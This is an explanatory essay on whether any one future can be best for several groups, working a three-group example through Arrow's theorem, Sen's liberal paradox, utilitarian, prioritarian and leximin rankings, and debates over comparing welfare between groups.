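# Can one future be best for everyone? The limits of adding up the interests of different groups

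## What "best for everyone" can mean

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine the preferences or interests of many individuals into one ranking of the options they share. Economists and philosophers mostly apply it to elections, taxes and the division of goods, but the theory doesn't limit how large an option can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists possible worlds as options, along with policy platforms and election candidates. Ranking possible worlds raises the old ethical question of whether any one way the world could go is best for everyone.

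Here, a future is a complete way the world could go, including who exists and how well each life goes. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person or animal living it. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. *The Elements of Well-Being* contrasts hedonism, which identifies welfare with pleasure, and the desire-fulfilment theory, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true, even if they never find out. The problem of ranking futures arises on either theory. A future's welfare profile lists the welfare level it gives each individual or group. Aggregation means combining their interests into one ranking of futures.

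A small example shows most of the difficulties. Three groups of equal size, A, B and C, face three possible futures. The groups could be classes, nations or species.

| Future | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| Y | 49 | 64 | 4 |
| Z | 16 | 25 | 36 |

Higher numbers mean better lives. We also assume that 25 for group B is exactly as good as 25 for group C. This is a strong assumption, especially if the groups are different species. Group A does best in X, group B in Y and group C in Z.

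### Three readings

In the literal sense, a future is best for everyone if no group would do better in any other. The example has no such future. X suits A best but is a disaster for B, which has 1 in X and would have 64 in Y.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that the literal reading could ever be true of human beings. He thought people differ too much for one kind of life to be best for all of them, though many utopian writers had assumed that one was. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, concludes from this that no world is best for everyone, and that the most one can hope for is a world that is best for each of its own inhabitants. This holds even when people share the same values, because two people who care about both liberty and equality but weight them differently will pick different worlds. Nozick himself proposed a framework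 in which many kinds of community exist side by side. His argument is limited in two ways. He judged worlds by the standards of the people living in them, which may not match how well their lives go. The conclusion also depends on how much people in fact differ, and Bader notes that if everyone had the same preferences, a single uniform community would be the right answer.

A future may instead be best overall, meaning that it comes first in an impartial ranking, one that takes account of every group and favours none. In the example, the winner depends on how the futures are ranked. Adding up welfare puts X first with 126, ahead of Y with 117 and Z with 77. Judging each future by its worst-off group puts Z first, because no group in Z falls below 16. Both methods are impartial, and they are two of the many social welfare functions, which are formulas that give each profile a number.

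Whatever the method, the future that is best overall may be bad for some of those in it. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the best-known believer in a best possible world, accepted this openly. *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, an extract from his *Theodicy* of 1710, tries to explain how a good God could have made a world with so much evil in it. Leibniz answered that God chose the best world as a whole, and that a part of the best whole need not be the best that one could have made of that part. He wrote that the happiness of rational creatures was one of God's aims, but neither the only aim nor the final one. Some creatures end up unhappy "by concomitance", as a by-product of greater goods elsewhere. Dr. Pangloss, in Voltaire's novel *Candide* (1759), refuses to admit that anything is bad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* treats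 him as an apparent caricature of Leibniz's optimism. Leibniz's actual claim allows for a great deal of misery, and he expressly denied that the best plan suits every creature at once.

The phrase can also mean, more modestly, a future to which no group has a strong objection. If any objection counts as strong, each group has a veto, and the three groups will block every move from one of the three futures to another. Suppose instead that a group has a strong objection only when its welfare falls below 10. That rules out X, where B has 1, and Y, where C has 4, and leaves Z. Or suppose that a group has a strong objection when it gets at least 60 less than it would in its favourite future. That rules out X, where B loses 63, and Z, where A loses 84, and leaves Y. If the threshold is 50 rather than 60, Y is ruled out too, because A loses 51 there. So this reading can pick out a single future,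 but whether it does, and which one, depends on the threshold and on whether it applies to a group's welfare or to its loss.

### Four conditions on a ranking

Most of the arguments about best futures use a handful of conditions that a ranking might meet. The least controversial is the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this principle, one future is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. For example, if group B's welfare in X rose from 1 to 2 and nothing else changed, the new future, (100, 2, 25), would be better than X. But the principle doesn't rank any of the original three futures above another. Each is one group's favourite, so moving to either of the others would make that group worse off.

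The standard doubt about the principle concerns gambles. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this problem comes from uncertainty about the outcome. The doubt has little force when each option is a fully specified future, as in the example.

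Anonymity is the condition that only the welfare levels matter, not who has them. If A and B swap fortunes in X, the result, (1, 100, 25), must rank equally with X. Anonymity strengthens the Pareto principle, because we can now rearrange each profile from the worst-off group to the best-off and compare place by place. Rearranged, X is (1, 25, 100), Y is (4, 49, 64) and Z is (16, 25, 36). Z has the highest minimum and X the highest maximum, with Y between them on both, so in every pair one future is better at the bottom and the other at the top. Ranking the three requires deciding how much a gain at the top is worth against a loss at the bottom, which neither condition specifies.

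Suppose X ranks at least as high as Y, which in turn ranks at least as high as Z. In a transitive ranking, X must then rank at least as high as Z too. Majority voting among the groups does not produce a transitive ranking, because groups A and C prefer X to Y and groups A and B prefer Y to Z, but groups B and C prefer Z to X.

A ranking is complete if, for every pair of futures, it ranks one as better or both as equally good. A ranking by the Pareto principle alone is transitive but incomplete, since it doesn't rank X against Y. Adding up welfare gives a complete ranking, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

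### How there can be no best future

If the list of futures is finite and the ranking is transitive and complete, at least one future is best. We can find one by going down the list and keeping the better of each pair, because the future left at the end is at least as good as every other.

If transitivity fails, the ranking may run in a circle, as it can under majority voting. Suppose that two of three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever option is chosen, a majority would rather have another.

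If completeness fails, some futures may be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If X and Y were equally good, any improvement to X would make it better than Y. But (100, 2, 25) is better than X by the Pareto principle and still unranked against Y.

Some philosophers think that values are never truly incomparable. Lloyd Strickland (2005), in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, argues for this with a device borrowed from the philosopher Ruth Chang. One world has 100 units of one good and 5 of another, and a second world has 5 and 100. They may look incomparable. A poor world with 5 units of each is plainly worse than both. If the poor world gains the smallest possible amount of the second good, it should still be comparable to the first world. The same should hold after each further tiny improvement, until the poor world has turned into the second world. Strickland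 concludes that the two rich worlds are comparable. The argument assumes that a tiny improvement can never make two comparable worlds incomparable. Anyone who believes in incomplete rankings will hold that comparability fails somewhere along the chain, even if nobody can identify the exact step. If the two goods are the welfare of two groups and the worlds are ranked by the Pareto principle, it fails at the first step.

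The last way there could be no best future is if every possible future has a better one. Leibniz argued that this could not be so. A perfectly wise and good God must choose the best, and if there were no best possible world, God would have had no reason to prefer any and would have created none. This argument assumes such a God, so it won't persuade a reader who doubts that one exists. The reply is that for every world there is a better one, a view that Kraay (2008), in *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds*, traces back to Thomas Aquinas. Richard Swinburne and Alvin Plantinga, both of whom Strickland quotes, gave the usual reason, which is that if happy beings make a world good, a few more of them make it better, and there is no largest number. Leibniz had answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that although a more perfect creature is always possible,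 the same need not be true of an infinite universe.

Strickland defends the best world differently. A world's goodness may depend on several goods that conflict. Variety and happiness conflict, for example, because a world with every kind of thing in it includes viruses and parasites. An aircraft designer trades weight against fuel efficiency and payload, and there could similarly be an ideal balance between variety and happiness, beyond which the happiness gained is worth less than the variety lost. This shows that endless improvement is not inevitable, but it doesn't prove that there is a best world, because conflict alone doesn't guarantee such a balance. If happiness is h and variety is 1/h, each doubling of happiness halves variety, yet their sum still grows without limit as h rises. There is a best balance only if the lost variety eventually outweighs the happiness gained, and Strickland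 grants that nobody has the information about weights needed to find where that would happen.

Klaas Kraay has tried to define the best world as a collection of every universe worth creating and no others. Daniel Rubio (2019), in *In Defense of No Best World*, objects that such a collection could always be improved by adding more copies of the good universes. If exact copies are impossible, the objection still works with near-copies, such as universes that differ only in which infinite number a certain mathematician likes best, because there are too many of those for any world to contain them all. Rubio's objection and the original reply to Leibniz both assume that adding more of a good thing always makes the whole better. Someone who judged worlds by their average welfare would reject that assumption.

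More than one future may also be best. Anonymity alone can produce ties, since if X is best and its mirror image (1, 100, 25) is possible too, both are best. Kraay describes a similar view about worlds, on which any unsurpassable world has trivially different variants of equal value. He distinguishes three cases for God's choice: there is one best world, every world has a better one, or there are infinitely many unsurpassable worlds. He assumes for simplicity that all worlds are comparable. Without that assumption, there may be several unsurpassable worlds that are not equally good.

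### Optimal and maximal futures

The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. By the Pareto principle, X, Y and Z are all maximal and none is optimal. A fourth future, V = (10, 1, 3), would be neither, since each of the other three is better. If the options form a strict cycle or improve without end, no option is maximal.

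Sen argues that reasoned choice needs only a maximal option, meaning one that is not judged worse than any other. In his example, a man named Ashraf can prevent one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Even after thinking it through as far as he can, Ashraf may find that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Sen separates this kind of gap, which no further reasoning would close, from a tentative one that more facts or thought might fill. In practice, both leave people having to choose without a complete ranking. Sen (1997) had already stressed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Buridan's ass, the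 donkey in the old story, starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, though either would have kept it alive.

Because the rule is permissive, a planner who feels free to swap any two unranked futures could go from (100, 2, 25) to Y, then from Y to X, and end up with a future worse than the first by the Pareto principle. Sen accepts that reasoning alone cannot settle which maximal option to take. But it can rule out options that are clearly worse than another, and he thinks some of the world's most urgent problems need no complete ranking beyond that. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society, in which Sen imagines Smith leaving more room for markets, but they could still agree firmly that slavery had to end. Among the four futures here, the same method eliminates V and leaves X, Y and Z, each favoured by a different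 group.

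## Ranking futures from each group's preferences alone

The welfare numbers for X, Y and Z would be hard to obtain in practice. Finding out that group B would do better in Y than in X is much easier than finding out that its welfare would be 64 in Y and 1 in X. It is harder still to know whether B's 25 is as good as C's 25. We can avoid these problems by keeping only the order in which each group ranks the futures. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), thought this was no great loss, because he saw no sense in adding one person's welfare to another's.

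If each group prefers the future in which it does better, this is what remains of the example:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | X | Y | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | X |
| Third choice | Z | X | Y |

A preference aggregation rule turns any such table into one social ranking. Majority voting on each pair, the obvious rule, produces a cycle here in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two groups to one. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose which future wins. If the groups vote on Y and Z first and put the winner against X, X wins. Starting with X and Z leads to Y, and starting with X and Y leads to Z.

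Three groups can rank three futures without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proportion rises with the number of voters and options. If every combination of preferences is equally likely, cycles are probable in large electorates, although even small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

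Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that any acceptable method should meet, and in 1951 he asked which methods meet them all. In their modern form, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of orders that the groups might have, including orders with ties.
- Ordering: the social ranking is always transitive and complete.
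- Unanimity: if every group prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of any two options depends only on how each group ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is no group whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever the other groups prefer.

Arrow proved that no preference aggregation rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of groups (at least two). Majority voting meets every condition except ordering.

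The usual proof assumes the first four conditions and shows in two steps that there must be a dictator. A coalition of groups is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the social ranking places that option higher too.

The expansion step shows that a coalition that can decide the ranking of one pair of futures against everyone else's opposition can decide the ranking of every pair. Suppose that a coalition gets X ranked above Y when all its members prefer X and everyone else prefers Y. Now let the members all rank X first, Y second and Z third, while everyone else ranks Y above both X and Z, with X and Z in either order. X is above Y by assumption, and Y is above Z by unanimity, so X is above Z by transitivity. By independence, this result can depend only on preferences between X and Z, and we have assumed only that the coalition's members prefer X. So the coalition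 is decisive for X over Z. A similar argument, with Z at the top of the members' order, shows that it is decisive for Z over Y. Repeating these two steps shows that it is decisive for every pair.

The contraction step shows that any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition. Starr and Moon (2010), in lecture notes at the University of California, San Diego, prove it with the same pattern of preferences as in the table. Suppose that A and B together are decisive. They both prefer Y to Z, so Y is above Z. Now consider X and Z:

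- If X is above Z, then A has prevailed alone, because B and C both prefer Z. By the expansion step, A is decisive about everything.
- If X is not above Z, then Z is at least as good as X, since the ranking is complete. Y is above Z, so by transitivity Y is above X. But only B prefers Y to X, so B has prevailed alone and is decisive about everything.

By unanimity, all the groups together are decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive coalition until one group is left, and that group is a dictator. This step requires a finite number of groups, since otherwise the splitting might never end.

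Cycles like the one in the table can therefore arise under rules other than majority voting. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved that any complete ranking rule that meets the other conditions will, for some preferences, produce a cycle through every option on the list, leaving no option outside the cycle to fall back on.

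### Giving up a premise

Since the five conditions can't all hold, anyone who wants a rule has to drop or weaken one. Few people want a dictator, though Arrow's term is broader than it sounds. Suppose one of three groups always happens to share the preferences of at least one of the others. Under majority voting it never loses, so it is a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though it has no special power. With an unrestricted domain, however, a dictator does have special power, because it prevails even when every other group disagrees.

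Dropping unanimity is no more attractive. A ranking of futures by how many species they contain would meet the other four conditions, since it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But it could rank one future above another even if every group preferred the second.

A better option is to restrict which preferences may occur. Suppose that the futures differ only in how warm the planet is, and that there are an odd number of species. Each species has an ideal temperature and likes a future less the further the planet's temperature is from that ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then gives a transitive ranking, with the median species' favourite future at the top. The median species is the one for which as many species have a warmer ideal as have a colder one. The winning temperature may still be terrible for species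 whose ideals are much warmer or colder.

Single-peakedness is plausible only when the futures differ along one dimension that matters to everyone. When preferences are single-peaked, the middle option of any three is nobody's worst. In the example each future is some group's worst, so no ordering of the futures makes the preferences single-peaked. Conflicts over shares often have the same problem. Suppose three classes must divide six units of land, each class cares only about its own share, and the possible divisions are (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The first division beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Some political scientists hope that discussion can make preferences more nearly single-peaked, and the results of experiments that poll citizens after they deliberate are consistent with this. But discussion may not help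 classes that disagree about who should have the land, and other species can't take part in it.

Independence is easier to give up. With three futures, the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives 3 points for each group's first choice, 2 for its second and 1 for its third. In the example, all three futures tie with 6 points. If Z is replaced with a future that is the same except that B has 0 instead of 25, B's order becomes Y, X, Z, and the scores become 7 for X, 6 for Y and 5 for Z. X now ranks above Y, although neither has changed. X moved ahead because B, which has only 1 in X, would do even worse in the new Z.

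This is a serious problem when the options are possible futures. The Borda count needs a finite list of options, and there is no natural list of futures comparable to an election's fixed list of candidates. Whoever draws up the list can change the ranking by adding or removing futures that nobody would choose.

Even so, independence has few enthusiastic defenders. In *Whither Social Choice?*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey calls it "much too restrictive" and points out that no criterion used in fair allocation or cost-benefit analysis satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his examples, which concerns envy. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether Ann envies Bob, we have to ask whether she would prefer a state in which they had swapped baskets. Under independence, we can't use her answer to compare the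 present division with some other one, because the swapped state is neither of the two. Anyone who cares about envy therefore has a good reason to reject independence. Dropping it allows some rankings built from preferences alone, but anyone who proposes one has to defend the particular extra preferences it uses.

### Giving up completeness

The Pareto principle already leaves X, Y and Z unranked against each other, so one option is to let the social ranking have gaps. John Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (1984) drops completeness and keeps Arrow's other conditions, including full transitivity. The contraction step then fails. If X is not above Z, we can't conclude that Z is at least as good as X, because the two may be unranked.

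Weymark proved that there is then exactly one oligarchy. If all its members prefer X to Y, the social ranking puts X above Y. Each member also has a veto. If it prefers X to Y, the ranking can't put Y above X or level with it. So when two members have opposite preferences about a pair, the pair stays unranked.

If A and B form the oligarchy in the example, any preference they share settles the ranking, whatever C prefers. Both prefer Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z. They disagree about X and Y, and about X and Z, so the ranking leaves those pairs open. X and Y are both maximal, and the only future eliminated is Z, which is C's favourite.

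A rule that treats the groups alike has to put all of them in the oligarchy. Weymark showed that if we also strengthen unanimity to the full Pareto principle, the only possible rule ranks one future at least as high as another exactly when every group finds it at least as good. As before, this leaves X, Y and Z unranked. Removing members from the oligarchy settles more comparisons but excludes more groups, and if only one member remains, that group is again a dictator.

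One might instead keep completeness and weaken transitivity, so that "better than" must be transitive but "equally good" need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this also leads to an oligarchy whose members have vetoes, but futures they disagree about are now ranked as equal instead of left unranked. Weymark notes that when no group is indifferent between any two options, an oligarchy with the same members leaves the same maximal options under either approach. In that case, calling the disputed futures equal doesn't help someone choose between them.

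### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that even the Pareto principle, which seems the safest assumption for ranking futures from preferences, can conflict with letting people run their own affairs.

Suppose a devout community and a secular one live side by side, and each decides whether to keep a weekly day of rest. The devout community wants to keep it, but wants even more for its neighbours to keep it. The secular community thinks the custom is a superstition and doesn't want to keep it, but would accept keeping it if that got its neighbours to stop. The two communities rank the four possible futures as follows, with 1 as the favourite.

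| Who keeps the day of rest | Devout community | Secular community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 4 |
| Only the secular community | 2 | 2 |
| Only the devout community | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a community's preference settles the ranking of any two futures that differ only in its own practice. The devout community's preference then puts "only the devout" above "neither", and the secular community's preference puts "neither" above "only the secular". But both communities prefer "only the secular" to "only the devout", so the Pareto principle puts it higher. The ranking is therefore circular, with each of these three futures below another. The remaining future, "both", can't be best either, because the secular community's preference puts "only the devout" above it.

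Sen's theorem shows that if a rule must work for all preferences and always leave a best option, it can't both respect unanimity and give each of two parties the final say over even one pair of options. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so it applies to the Borda count too. Adding information about welfare doesn't avoid the conflict, because if each community's order reflects its welfare, any formula that respects unanimity will put "only the secular" above "only the devout" and so override one of the two rights.

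Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is the weak point. The communities agree about that pair only because each cares so much about how the other lives, and a believer in rights may doubt that such preferences should count. Fleurbaey discusses a more selective response, "laundering" the preferences by counting only what each group wants for itself and leaving its views about others to democratic debate. The conflict in the example then disappears, because the devout community keeps the day and the secular one doesn't, as each wants for itself. This response fits a hedonist view of welfare fairly well, since on that view the neighbours' habits affect a group's welfare only if they cause it pleasure or pain. It fits the desire-fulfilment theory less well, unless that theory excludes desires about other people's lives. Fleurbaey also thinks some preferences about others deserve respect, so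 someone has to decide which ones are acceptable. He accepts wanting not to come last, but not wanting others brought down for the sake of equality.

Another reply is that Sen misdescribed rights. Nozick and later the economist Robert Sugden, among others, held that a right permits someone to act but doesn't give them power over a social ranking. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, illustrate this with two people who each choose between a white shirt and a blue one. Neither knows the other's preferences, so both choose cautiously and wear white. The second person would have worn blue if he had known what the first would choose. On Sen's definition, this outcome can violate the second person's right, but both people chose freely and it is hard to see how anyone violated a right.

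This account works well for choosing a shirt, but Pattanaik and Xu think it misses part of many other rights. An employer may be allowed to dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, so a list of permitted actions is not enough unless it also takes account of motives. The reply also doesn't remove the disagreement about which future is better. If the two communities are free to act and make no deal, only the devout one keeps the day, though both would prefer that only the other did. They might agree to exchange practices, which would be a bargain about their rights. If they don't, the Pareto principle still ranks the exchange higher. A defender of this view of rights can accept that ranking and deny that it entitles anyone to impose the exchange.

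### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An obvious objection to using Arrow's theorem here is that Arrow wanted a rule that would work for any preferences people might have, but a complete future already includes how well each group's life goes. Group A's welfare is 100 in X and 49 in Y, so if its preferences follow its welfare, it can't prefer Y to X. There is then only one set of preferences, and the theorem doesn't prevent us from ranking X, Y and Z for that set.

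In 1976, the economists Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng answered a similar objection by proving versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the social ranking to treat two pairs of options the same way if the groups' preferences over them follow the same pattern. When the list of options is varied enough, an impossibility result again follows.

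The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how demanding neutrality is with two cases. In the first, Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor, and we can take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. In the second, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, but the transfer still goes from Peter to Paul. Their preferences are the same as before, so neutrality requires the same verdict on both transfers. Most people would approve of the first and object to the second because they consider which man is much worse off, but the preference orderings don't include that information.

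Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result holds even if we know how strongly each group prefers one future to another, as long as we can't compare one group's welfare with another's. Arrow's theorem rules out any general method that uses preference orders alone and meets his conditions, but it doesn't show that no future is best. We can still add up welfare or judge by the worst-off group, since both methods compare welfare between groups.

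## Social welfare functions and the comparison of welfare between groups

Social welfare functions rank options by giving each welfare profile a number. The philosopher Jacob Nebel notes in *Utils and Shmutils* that the American economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson began using them, and that Arrow and Sen developed the approach further. Sen's version, from 1970, starts with welfare numbers instead of preference orders. Each of Arrow's conditions has a counterpart in this setting, and Nebel points out in *Ethics without numbers* (2023) that the counterparts are consistent with each other. Adding up welfare meets all of them, but so do several other methods, and these methods give different results for X, Y and Z.

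### Three formulas

Let a, b and c be the welfare of groups A, B and C. The utilitarian formula is a + b + c. If the groups differed in size, we would multiply each term by the number of members in that group.

The prioritarian formula is g(a) + g(b) + g(c), where g rises with welfare but more and more slowly. If g is the square root, raising a group's welfare from 1 to 4 adds as much to the total as raising it from 81 to 100, so a gain counts for more when it goes to a group that is badly off. The numbers here already measure welfare, and prioritarians think that a unit of welfare itself matters more when the recipient has less of it. This is different from the familiar point that a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

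Leximin ranks futures by the welfare of their worst-off group, breaks ties by the second-worst-off, and so on. It has to be stated as a procedure because no formula that gives each profile a single number can reproduce all the tie-breaks. When there are no ties, as in the example, comparing the lowest number in each profile is enough to rank them.

| Method | X | Y | Z | First place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
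| Sum | 126 | 117 | 77 | X |
| Sum of square roots | 16 | 17 | 15 | Y |
| Welfare of the worst-off group | 1 | 4 | 16 | Z |

Moving from X to Y, group B gains 63 while A and C together lose 72. A utilitarian counts this as a net loss of 9. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each group's welfare gives B's gains extra weight because B starts from 1, where gains matter most. Leximin goes further and gives the worst-off group absolute priority. It would rank a future of (5, 5, 5) above Y because the worst-off group has 5 instead of 4, even though A would fall from 49 to 5 and B from 64 to 5.

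These methods are closely related. In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of formulas for incomes which, when we apply it to welfare, sets

g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ),

or g(w) = log w when γ = 1. The parameter γ, which is zero or more, measures how much priority the worse off get. A small gain to a group at 4 counts (100 ÷ 4)^γ times as much as the same gain to a group at 100. That is once when γ is 0, five times when γ is 1/2, and 625 times when γ is 2. Setting γ to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1/2 gives the same ranking as square roots, and raising it without limit brings the ranking ever closer to leximin. In the example, X comes first as long as γ is below about 0.24, Y comes first between there and about 0.94, and Z comes first above that.

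Welfare rankings based on real data can also depend on how much weight is given to equality of opportunity. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) groups Americans by their parents' income and ranks birth cohorts using a prioritarian formula with a single parameter for aversion to unequal opportunity. Mobility between generations, measured by how little parents' incomes predict their children's, fell substantially between the cohorts born in the 1950s and the 1960s. With a low but plausible value of the parameter, social welfare did not fall correspondingly. Few rankings of cohorts or regions held across all the values considered.

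### What each method has to compare

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) lists three things that welfare numbers can let us compare between groups: levels, units and zero points. We compare levels when we judge that B is worse off than C. We compare units when we judge that B would gain more than A would lose. We compare zero points when we identify a level for each group that counts as zero welfare.

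To find out which comparisons a method relies on, we can change the numbers and see whether the ranking changes. If we add 1,000 to B's welfare in every future, the totals become 1,126, 1,117 and 1,077, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. But B is no longer the worst-off group in any future, the lowest numbers become 25, 4 and 16, and leximin puts X first. If we instead replace each original number with its square root, leximin still puts Z first because the order of the levels is unchanged, but the sum now favours Y. The utilitarian ranking therefore needs comparable units, and leximin needs comparable levels.

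Prioritarian formulas need both, and Atkinson's also needs a zero point. If we add 100 to every number in the example, the sum of square roots favours X instead of Y, because B's welfare rises from 1 to 101 and is no longer so far below A's 200 in proportion. Atkinson's formula also fails for lives with negative welfare, because a negative number has no real square root.

Utilitarians can rank futures without a zero point for welfare. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) explains this by comparing welfare with temperature. Two systems at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water, not the absence of temperature. We can still add up how much each system warms or cools. Utilitarians comparing X with Y can likewise add a gain of 63 to losses of 51 and 21 without claiming that either future contains a total amount of welfare. Nebel doubts that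 we can take such totals for granted. We add lengths by laying rods end to end, and adding welfare would require a similar operation, such as imagining one person living several lives in sequence. Every version he examines depends on controversial claims about what makes a life good. This problem matters little when the same groups exist in every future, but it matters a great deal when their numbers vary.

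The utilitarian choice in the example depends heavily on B's unit. If B's true welfare is k times the number in the table, the totals are 125 + k for X and 53 + 64k for Y. Y therefore overtakes X when k exceeds 8/7, meaning that the table underestimates B's welfare by more than an eighth. Leximin is far less sensitive here. It ranks Z first for any k between 0.16 and 16, although that is partly because the welfare of the worst-off group differs so much between the three futures.

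Some economists have hoped that the available comparisons would settle which formula to use. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), an engineering paper, starts from which changes to the numbers should leave the ranking unchanged, and this largely determines the form of the formula. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the best-known result of this kind in 1977. Suppose that only levels are comparable, so that applying the same increasing function to every number must leave the ranking unchanged. If the ranking also meets the Pareto principle, anonymity and separability (which requires us to ignore groups whose welfare is the same in both futures), it must be either leximin or its opposite, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off group. In the example, leximax would choose X because A's welfare there is 100.

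Nebel rejects the inference from how welfare is measured to how futures must be ranked. If we square every number in a profile, the result may describe the same lives on a new scale or different lives on the old one. The ranking has to stay the same only in the first case. Suppose we choose the quality of life that the table labels 40 and rank futures first by how many groups live above it, using leximin to break ties. Y comes first because two groups are above 40 there, compared with one in X and none in Z. This method uses only comparisons of levels, yet it is neither leximin nor leximax. On a new scale, the chosen quality of life would have a new label, but the ranking would be the same.

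One could object that the level is arbitrary. Nebel grants that there may be good reasons to avoid special levels, and that a theory without them is preferable, all else being equal. But these reasons are ethical and don't follow from the limits of measurement.

### Whether welfare can be compared at all

In the 1930s, the British economist Lionel Robbins made the main case against comparing welfare between people. We can observe what B chooses, and its choices between gambles may show how strongly it prefers one future to another. But if we double all the numbers we use to represent B's welfare, they fit those choices equally well. A's choices don't fix the scale for B either, and nobody can look into both minds to check. Robbins concluded that comparisons between people are value judgements without scientific content, though he accepted that economists need such judgements when they address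 policy.

Robbins's argument combines two of the sceptical worries that Coakley lists in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*. One is that comparing welfare would require introspection across minds, which is impossible. The other is that everything we know about each individual is compatible with a range of welfare numbers. In the example, the second worry alone leaves the utilitarian choice between X and Y open if the range for k includes 8/7.

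The economist John Harsanyi replied that we compare other people's welfare much as we attribute feelings to them. If two people have similar bodies and react similarly to hunger or grief, we have no evidence for the extra hypothesis that one of them suffers a hundred times as much. Where tastes or upbringing differ, we can try to imagine being in the other person's position with that person's tastes. A sceptic can answer that similar behaviour doesn't prove similar feeling, but the same doubt would apply to whether other people feel anything, and few economists who reject comparisons doubt that. A more serious limit is that Harsanyi's reply relies on similarity, so it supports comparisons between social classes much better than between species.

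Sen replied that comparisons needn't be exact to be useful. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Anyone who thinks the answer is obviously no accepts some comparisons, even if they could never quantify Nero's pleasure. Sen proposed allowing a range of possible units of welfare and ranking one future above another only if its total is higher for every unit in the range.

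Suppose we know only that k, the correction to B's numbers, lies between 1/2 and 2. X and Y both have higher totals than Z throughout that range. They stay unranked against each other, because which of them has the higher total depends on whether k is above or below 8/7. The ranking is incomplete, but it eliminates Z, which the Pareto principle alone could not do. How much this method can rank depends on how narrow a range we can defend. If k could be as high as 4, Z would have a higher total than X at the top of the range, and only Y would still have a higher total than Z throughout.

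Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, return to Robbins's problem of finding a common unit. They look for something outside the individuals against which everyone's welfare can be measured. In their simplest case, each person's welfare is the amount they have of one good plus some personal function of a second good. An extra unit of the first good then raises the welfare of whoever receives it by exactly one, so that good can serve as the measuring unit. They extend this from single goods to any consistent family of changes, such as increasing all the quantities by the same proportion. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, has to add up welfare.

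Caradonna and Raines use their common unit to show when a planner can consistently treat people as if they shared a scale. They do not claim that it measures what people feel. Some sets of preferences have no common unit, and others have several, which can lead to different rankings. They show that three well-known methods for preferences over gambles are all sums that differ only in their unit. Harsanyi's method adds the groups' numbers, the second first rescales them so that each group's worst option is 0 and its best is 1, and the third adds their logarithms. If we treat the numbers in the example as describing preferences over gambles, the rescaled totals are about 1.66 for X, 1.39 for Y and 1.38 for Z, while adding logarithms measured from a baseline of 0 ranks Z first. Choosing between the units takes a further economic or ethical argument, so the comparison still involves the value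 judgement Robbins described, though in a narrower form.

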